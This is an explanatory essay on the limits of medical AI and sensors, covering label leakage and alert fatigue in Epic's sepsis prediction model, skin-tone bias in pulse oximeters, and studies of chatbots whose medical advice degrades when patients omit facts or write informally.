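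Clinicians usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Among the 3,766 hospitalisations with sepsis that Kamran and colleagues studied, 84.8% had an order for lactate, blood cultures (tests for microbes in the blood), antibiotics or fluids before that point. When staff ordered antibiotics, they typically did so 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. A score that jumps after the order but before the patient meets the criteria looks like a successful prediction in the data, even though a clinician had already acted.

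Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the input. The doctor's order really does contain information about the disease, so a model that uses it can be accurate. For the patient, what matters is how much the alert adds to what the staff already know:

I(y, z | c),

where y is the disease, z the alert and c the clinician's knowledge. If the alert depends only on what the clinician has already noticed and ordered, this quantity is zero, however accurate the alert is.

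The patients who most need an alert are those whose sepsis the staff have overlooked. They are also likely to have the fewest test results, so the model has the least data on them.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not raise an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is how a nurse experiences the model's accuracy.

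A lower alert threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Researchers judge a model across all thresholds using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

A good AUROC can go with mostly false alerts, because positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

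positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) have sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity flags 160 of them. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 980 of the 9,800 patients without sepsis. About 14% of its 1,140 alerts are therefore correct.

If poorer input, such as loose sensors that make a normal pulse look fast, lowers the specificity to 80%, the model still flags the same 160 patients with sepsis, but false alerts double to 1,960 and only about 7.5% of alerts are correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the total checking time rises from 190 hours to 353.

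A nurse now sees about twelve false alerts for each correct one, instead of six. Staff who see so many false alarms may stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. If they ignore half of all alerts regardless of which are correct, the hospital acts on only 40% of sepsis cases, although the model's sensitivity is still 80%. Automation bias is the opposite error. Commanders reportedly dismissed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, which would be closer to alert fatigue.

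### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the original model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

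At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It identified 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%, so about 12% of the alerts were correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look into 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more. Changing the threshold also can't improve the model's AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC covers every threshold.

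Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but called its definition, which used only billing codes, imprecise. A billing code shows that the hospital diagnosed sepsis during the stay but not when the sepsis began, so it is hard to tell from the code whether an alert came in time. A summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. If so, the model was partly using signs of treatment to predict treatment.

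The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. The meta-analysis combined three studies, covering 922,754 encounters or patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied far more between hospitals than chance would explain. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A working alert could have been especially useful at those hospitals.

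### Scores from before anyone had acted

Kamran and colleagues then tested how much of the original model's accuracy came from clinicians. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest test kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids.

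| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In this group, 4.9% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert that is correct 5% of the time is about as useful as picking patients at random. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers removed only the scores that came after a blood culture order, which doctors tend to place when they strongly suspect sepsis. Removing the scores that came after an order for fluids hardly changed the AUROC.

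Besides leakage, the fall could also be due to records containing less data of every kind early in a stay. They held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore compared patients with similar amounts of data. The model still did worse before treatment, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, so both models were worse at giving the early warning a hospital would want. Since no order could leak into the simple model directly, much of its fall probably reflects how hard early prediction is. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple one, and this difference is better evidence that Epic's model relied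 on clinicians' orders than its fall alone.

### More alerts from fewer patients

COVID-19 changed the patients whose data the model received. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original model at four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients (35% fewer) and 1,363 alerts a day (43% more), so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

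Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but this can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be a rate of only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, many presumably with COVID-19.

This is distribution shift, because the model learned from patients treated between 2013 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed. The shift did not necessarily make the model less accurate. Wong and Cao's team did not measure accuracy, and COVID-19 patients often were dangerously ill. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which Epic's model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite the large difference in alerts. Even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis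 procedures for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. Staff then relied on their own judgement. The pause probably did patients little harm, given how poorly the model had predicted sepsis at the same hospital before clinicians acted. But it depended on nurses complaining and on someone having the authority to switch the alerts off. A daily count of alerts per patient would have shown the change without anyone having to complain, and staff can calculate it without knowing which patients actually have sepsis.

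### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train the model on their own patients' data, which should reduce the mismatch between the developer's data and theirs.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had adopted the new version of the model. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

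| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Correct alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in cases caught | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

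The new version beat the old one at every site, and its accuracy barely fell when the researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. The results are close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts was correct because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

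The last row of the table covers missing input. Epic sensibly advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. But the study then had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it catches about 42% of the total. How long the model stays unusable depends on how fast a hospital draws and analyses blood.

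Dutta and colleagues tested the same version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained it on local patients and ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing anyone the scores. When staff can see an alert, a doctor may respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which can make the alert look correct. The hidden scores had an AUROC of 0.89, which suggests that the good results elsewhere do not depend on that effect.

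Two details in their data are reasons for caution. Some 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were presumably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among those who were admitted, where the decision is harder, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, although excluding scores recorded after culture or antibiotic orders made no difference. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result does not fit that conclusion well, but another measure of accuracy improved in the same test, so the mix of patients had probably changed as well.

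Alert fatigue remains a risk. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21.2% of encounters, and 11.4% of those flags were correct. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting 60% as a useful target. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and Currey's team found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it does not make any single alert more likely to be correct.

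### Suspicion in the answer key

A model with no orders among its inputs would still learn from clinicians' suspicions, because the definition of sepsis uses them too. Both 2026 studies relied mainly on Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers who apply it to records count an infection as suspected when the patient had a culture and antibiotics. A patient who died of sepsis that nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as not having had it. An alert for that patient would count as a false alarm, and a model trained on such records would learn to give similar patients low scores.

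The definition of sepsis considerably changes the results. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

The recorded time of onset is also doubtful. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before that onset, which would be too late by the surveyed clinicians' standard. But people reading a written case can give it their full attention, and at the four systems in the other study, the model was typically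 hours ahead of the staff in the cases it caught.

Some developers have tried to get better labels. In *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, a specialist sepsis team confirmed cases within hours of detection. The team looked not only at patients whom doctors suspected of having sepsis, but also at those with abnormal laboratory values and everyone admitted to intensive care. This would find some cases ward staff had missed, though it costs far more than a database query.

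Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children, enable preemptive care* (2025) announced the first AI models to predict sepsis in children under the new Phoenix criteria. Elizabeth Alpern, who led the work, said the models identified children in emergency departments who would later develop sepsis, without flagging too many others. This is the developers' own account of how well the models predict sepsis, and it doesn't address whether using them improves survival.

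### Whether patients do better

An accurate alert helps only if staff respond to it and treat the patient earlier than they would have without it. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the original Epic model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. The 2026 multicentre study was not designed to measure deaths, and nobody at Mass General Brigham saw the alerts.

The most favourable evidence on alerts in general comes from *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies. Patients had a 19% lower risk of dying in emergency departments that used sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The studies covered different kinds of alert systems, so the result does not show that Epic's model saves lives. Hospitals may also train staff and change procedures when they introduce an alert, which could explain some of the difference.

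Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues consider the study open to serious bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the alert may have led staff to diagnose milder cases.

A hypothetical example shows how large that second effect can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with diagnosed sepsis die. Once the alert is in use, staff also diagnose another 50 patients with milder sepsis, 2 of whom die, as they would have without the alert. Mortality among patients with diagnosed sepsis falls from 20% to 14.7%, and the odds of death fall by 31%, although the alert has saved nobody. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing deaths among all admitted patients, whatever their diagnosis,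 and by choosing at random which wards or hospitals get the alert first.

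## Pulse oximeters: a sensor that is biased by skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a device, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates the oxygen level in a patient's blood. Hospitals use it to monitor patients, some sepsis models take its readings as input, and health services supplied simple versions to people at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, pulse oximeters give higher readings for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin and the same blood oxygen level. The difference is often only a percentage point or two, but it can matter a great deal near the level at which doctors act.

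### How light becomes a reading

Doctors want to know a patient's arterial oxygen saturation (SaO₂), the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The most reliable way to measure it is to draw blood from an artery and analyse it. A pulse oximeter estimates it by shining red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) through the finger, and this estimate is called SpO₂. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than haemoglobin that doesn't.

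Skin and bone absorb light too, so the device uses the pulse to pick out the arterial blood. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, and the light that gets through flickers slightly. The device compares the flicker (AC) with the steady light (DC) at each wavelength:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared).

A rough textbook formula then gives SpO₂ = 110 − 25R, so if R is 0.88, the reading is 88%. Manufacturers instead use their own curves, measured on volunteers.

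Skin pigment does not cancel out completely, although in theory it should, because it weakens the flicker and the steady light by the same proportion. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that pigment makes the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen, so R rises too little as oxygen falls. If R reached only 0.72 instead of 0.88, the formula would give 92%. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) adds that a weaker red signal is also noisier, so readings for people with darker skin should scatter more.

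### What blood samples showed

Researchers have reported since at least 1990 that pulse oximeters give higher readings in Black patients. Sjoding and colleagues revived the question in 2020 with a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that in that comparison, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. A dangerously low oxygen level that the oximeter fails to show is called occult hypoxaemia.

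Later studies mostly found a gap in the same direction, though often a smaller one. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, occult hypoxaemia occurred in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children. These studies relied on the race in a patient's record, which is a poor measure of skin tone at the sensor site.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They compared 11,018 oximeter readings with paired blood results from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, and measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for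 those with light skin, depending on the model.

The NHS had told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin were still above 94%, depending on the oximeter model, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Each oximeter model missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin as in those with light skin.

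A simple calculation shows how such a small bias can have such a large effect. If a patient's true saturation is 92% and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of readings will be above 94%. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high on average, that share rises to about 40%.

Martin and colleagues also found that the effect of skin tone on accuracy depended on the patient's oxygen saturation. At high saturations, all five models read too low, so the higher readings for dark skin could be closer to the truth, and they caused fewer false alarms. Below a saturation level that differed between models, the devices read too high, and darker skin made the error worse. Patients most need an accurate reading in this lower range. Poor circulation may have made the effect larger in critically ill patients than in people at home.

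Some studies found no meaningful effect. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier hospital studies with about 400 patients each. One found greater bias in darker skin and the other found no difference, but both judged skin tone subjectively. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) tested 75 healthy volunteers and found average errors of −0.20 points for Black participants and −0.05 for White participants. Both authors work for Masimo, which makes the device, and healthy volunteers are easier to measure than patients with poor circulation. But Masimo says it calibrated this device on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin, so a smaller bias is plausible.

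### Whether the error delays treatment

An oximeter that reads too high can delay treatment, because doctors use oxygen thresholds to decide who gets extra oxygen or a hospital bed. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) cites research that linked reliance on oximeters during the pandemic to a disproportionate rise in the risk of intensive care and death among non-White patients.

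The evidence that this bias harms patients is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical effects. Patients with occult hypoxaemia, meaning low oxygen that the oximeter missed, fairly consistently did worse than other patients, and there were signs that Black patients with the condition received poorer treatment. However, it is hard to tell how much harm the oximeter caused, because very sick patients are more likely both to have poor circulation, which disturbs the reading, and to die for other reasons.

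### From the reading to a rule or a model

Suppose a patient's true saturation is 88%, the oximeter reads 92%, and the triage rule is to act below 90%. Staff will not act, even though the software applied the rule correctly. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* gives the usual overestimate in patients with darker skin as 2 to 4 points, so this error is at the top of that range. The NHS home scheme would have caught this patient because it sent people to an emergency department at 92% or lower. That higher threshold leaves a margin for error but causes more false alarms.

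A trained model can make the same mistake less visibly. Suppose a model multiplies the odds of deterioration by e^0.25 for each point of lost saturation, and calculates a 30% risk for this patient at an input of 88%. At an input of 92%, the odds are multiplied by e^−1, or about 0.37, and the calculated risk falls to about 14%. If the alert threshold is 20%, staff receive no alert. Other inputs, such as a fast breathing rate, could still push the risk above 20%, so a model has some protection that a single saturation threshold lacks.

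Researchers have measured how this bias affects a score for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. The score counts the breathing events per hour in which oxygen saturation drops by at least 4%. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026) reports that, in two large cohorts, the share of breathing events that met this criterion was 21% and 20% lower in Black participants than in White ones. If a White patient had 18 counted events an hour, a Black patient with the same breathing would have about 14. Doctors commonly classify 15 or more as moderate apnoea, so the Black patient's apnoea would look mild.

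A constant bias could not explain this, because it would cancel out when the software subtracts one reading from another. The result fits better with the pig experiment, in which pigment reduced the response to a fall in oxygen. If the device showed only 80% of each drop, a true drop of 4.5 points would appear as 3.6 and would not count. Differences in physiology could also contribute, but an alternative score that uses changes in heart rate detected similar numbers of events in Black and White participants.

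A model can also learn the bias from oximeter readings used as training data. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a system that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing and was trained with oximeter readings as the correct answers. Those readings were higher on average for Black participants than for White ones, but the model's predictions for the two groups were more similar, presumably because breathing carries little information about skin colour. This is encouraging, but if the oximeters read too high overall, the model may have learned to do so for everyone, and comparing its predictions with more oximeter readings would not reveal the error.

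### Why more data does not remove the error

Averaging several readings from the same device can make a wrong decision more likely, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes offset the bias. In the example, suppose the oximeter always reads 4 points too high and also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single reading then has a 16% chance of falling below 90% and prompting staff to act. The average of four readings has a 2.3% chance, and the average of sixteen has almost none.

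A more accurate model does not solve the problem either if its developers measure accuracy against oximeter readings, because the best possible model would predict the oximeter's 92% for this patient. Training against arterial samples helps, but a model with no information related to skin tone can learn only the average error across patients.

Patwari and colleagues compared 218,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood results from US intensive care units and found that the readings were 1.71 points too high on average. The average error was 1.58 points for White patients, who supplied 80.8% of the pairs, and 2.60 points for Black patients. A model that subtracted 1.71 points from every reading would leave White patients' readings 0.13 points too low on average and Black patients' readings 0.89 points too high. Ten times as much data with the same mix of patients would give the same result.

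An arterial blood sample shows the patient's actual oxygen level, but only for the moment when staff take it. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found that a recent match between the oximeter and a blood sample gave some reassurance that a patient with a later normal reading did not have low oxygen, but less for Black patients than for White patients. A hospital therefore can't check the device once and then trust it for the rest of the stay.

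Martin and colleagues advise doctors to give trends more weight than single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin. This should help if the bias is constant. But if pigment also makes drops in oxygen saturation look smaller than they are, a dangerous drop may look mild.

### Correction by race

Because the average error differs by race, one proposal is to subtract more from Black patients' readings, or equivalently to act at a higher reading. Patwari and colleagues tested this by using the oximeter to detect saturations below 88%.

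| | White patients, act below 88.5% | Black patients, act below 88.5% | Black patients, act below 90.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen detected | 30% | 22% | 29.4% |
| False alarms among other patients | 2.5% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The higher threshold nearly equalised detection but widened the gap in false alarms. No pair of thresholds could equalise both, because the readings for Black patients were also more scattered, and subtracting a fixed amount from them does not reduce that scatter.

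Race is also a poor proxy for skin tone. Patwari and colleagues point out that the United States long classified anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, so the category covers a wide range of skin tones. Some people also belong to more than one racial group. Suppose half the patients in a category have readings that are 1 point too high and the other half have readings that are 3 points too high. Correcting every reading by the average error of 2 points would make the first half's readings 1 point too low and leave the second half's 1 point too high, so the patients with the darkest skin would still be the most likely to have their low oxygen missed.

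These are good reasons not to treat a race-based correction as a solution, but it could still be useful. In the table, the higher threshold detects about a third more cases among Black patients but causes 12 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients without low oxygen. If the next step is a quick check by a nurse, the extra detections may justify the false alarms. A hospital could also raise the threshold for everyone, which requires no racial category but causes more false alarms among White patients.

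Correcting by measured skin tone avoids the proxy. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* explores this in computer simulations of light passing through tissue, but does not test it on patients. The right correction would also depend on the oximeter model and the true saturation. At high saturations, where the five NHS models read too low, subtracting points would increase the error.

### Better sensors and US regulation

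A better sensor would remove the error before it reached any software. In July 2026, Philips (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a new clip sensor. By the company's own figures, the sensor's accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between groups with light and dark skin, at oxygen saturations of 85% to 100%.

Regulators have mostly judged oximeters by their root mean square error, which combines bias and random error:

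A_rms = √(bias² + random error²).

This measure, A_rms, can hide a bias. A device with a random error of 2.5 points and no bias has an A_rms of 2.5. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high for one group, its A_rms for that group is √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9, which is still below a limit of 3. Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard requires tests on only ten people and has no requirements for skin tone.

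FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, recommends testing on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The difference in average error between groups should be below 1.5 percentage points at saturations above 85%, and below 3.5 percentage points from 70% to 85%. Martin and colleagues consider the first limit too loose because, in their study, biases of up to about that size were associated with large differences in missed cases.

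The FDA has not finalised the guidance, which would not be legally binding even in its final form. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "under construction". In October 2026, the FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for the following twelve months, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on the market could meet the new criteria without major changes.

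Meanwhile, the FDA has loosened its approach to related products. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) reports that, under a January 2026 policy, wearables that estimate oxygen saturation may count as general wellness products if they meet certain conditions. The FDA does not regulate such products as medical devices. It also revised its guidance on decision-support software that month. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the new version drops a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, two factors the FDA had previously considered when deciding whether to treat such software as a medical device.

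## Medical advice from language models: incomplete and badly worded descriptions

A chatbot that gives medical advice runs on a language model, which is software that has learned from huge amounts of text how to reply to a message. It receives whatever the patient types and usually has no blood test or view of the patient to check the message against. A frightened or exhausted person may leave out the most important symptom, guess at a harmless cause or stop reading halfway through the reply.

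One in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

### A patient who does not mention insulin

In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into ChatGPT (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). It listed the common symptoms of food poisoning and advised resting, sipping clear fluids and later trying toast, rice or bananas. It then listed reasons to seek urgent care and ended with four questions, one of them about age and major medical conditions.

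If the patient has diabetes and skipped an insulin injection because they weren't eating, vomiting, thirst, stomach pain and strange breathing could mean diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), an emergency in which acids build up in the blood for lack of insulin. ChatGPT's reply could have been some help to such a patient, because it listed significant medical conditions and being unable to keep fluids down for more than six to eight hours as reasons for urgent care. But the patient would have had to read that far while ill and realise that diabetes counted as a significant condition.

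A clinician would have asked questions first, and Hua and colleagues list early ones about diabetes and its type, insulin and missed doses, blood glucose and ketones (the acids involved), thirst, stomach pain, breathing, confusion, and whether someone is there to help. Such interviews are a large part of diagnosis. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

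Hua and colleagues also ran the case as a fixed script on three models chosen to resemble those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In their first replies, all three gave home-care advice without asking about chronic illness or regular medication. Later in the script, the patient mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot, then stomach pain, odd breathing and a plan to go to sleep. All three models had the medical knowledge to recognise possible DKA and recommend more urgent care, but they did so only after the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, which they had not asked about.

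Across four such cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the fourth case, the patient opened with "chest hurt", and all three models began with warning signs and questions. The danger seems greatest when the patient first guesses at a harmless cause. Bad spelling also caused trouble. When a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", meaning alcohol, one model thought he meant water and called small sips a good idea.

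A short instruction to ask before advising cut the pieces of early advice from 9 to none, but it did not make the models ask the right question. In a further test, a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked. Diabetes came up before a scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. These are tiny numbers from a preprint, with one run per case. The researchers wrote the cases and judged the replies themselves. They included no human clinicians and no patients who really had food poisoning, for whom the extra questions would be a small burden.

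### Changing the words but not the facts

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether wording alone can change the advice. They took 61 questions from cancer patients (largely generated by GPT-4) and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit, and altered each in nine ways meant to leave the medical content intact. Simple code added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in upper or lower case. A language model made the tone hesitant or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered the questions.

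A language model can give different answers to the same message, so a changed answer proves nothing by itself. The researchers therefore subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the original message again:

effect of wording = changes after rewording − changes after repeating the original.

The table gives the results, in percentage points, for whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

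| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The added errors kept people away from care, but errors in other directions fell, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no change. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

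The effect of dramatic language is the largest but also the least certain, because a small language model did the rewriting and may have changed more than the tone. In a later study of urgency ratings, a physician checked 60 messages that a language model had rewritten in patients' language and found that the urgency or content had changed in eight. Converting text to lower case removes no facts, so the 4.6 points in the last row are better evidence that style alone matters. However, another language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers had doctors' answers for only some of the cases.

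They also altered 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases and tested the models in several formats, including simulated conversations with patients. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the change and the format. The models remained sensitive to wording even in the simulated conversations, where they could ask about anything unclear.

### The same models with and without the public

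In the trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any source they normally would, and collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024.

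When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, 26 points below what the models achieved alone. A further and larger loss, of at least 34 points, occurred when participants left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

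The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user added symptoms later. The users had every fact in front of them in writing and were not ill. A sick person might leave out more, though someone who feels a symptom may be less likely to forget it. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld information to test the model.

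The models also made errors of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants had trouble picking out the right answer even when the model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. One participant said one reason was that the AI had seemed confident.

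Exam scores did not predict how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, although people use them for very different tasks. Replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient did not solve the problem, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

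### How urgently to seek care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how soon to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex and adding obstacles to care or remarks from friends and family. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

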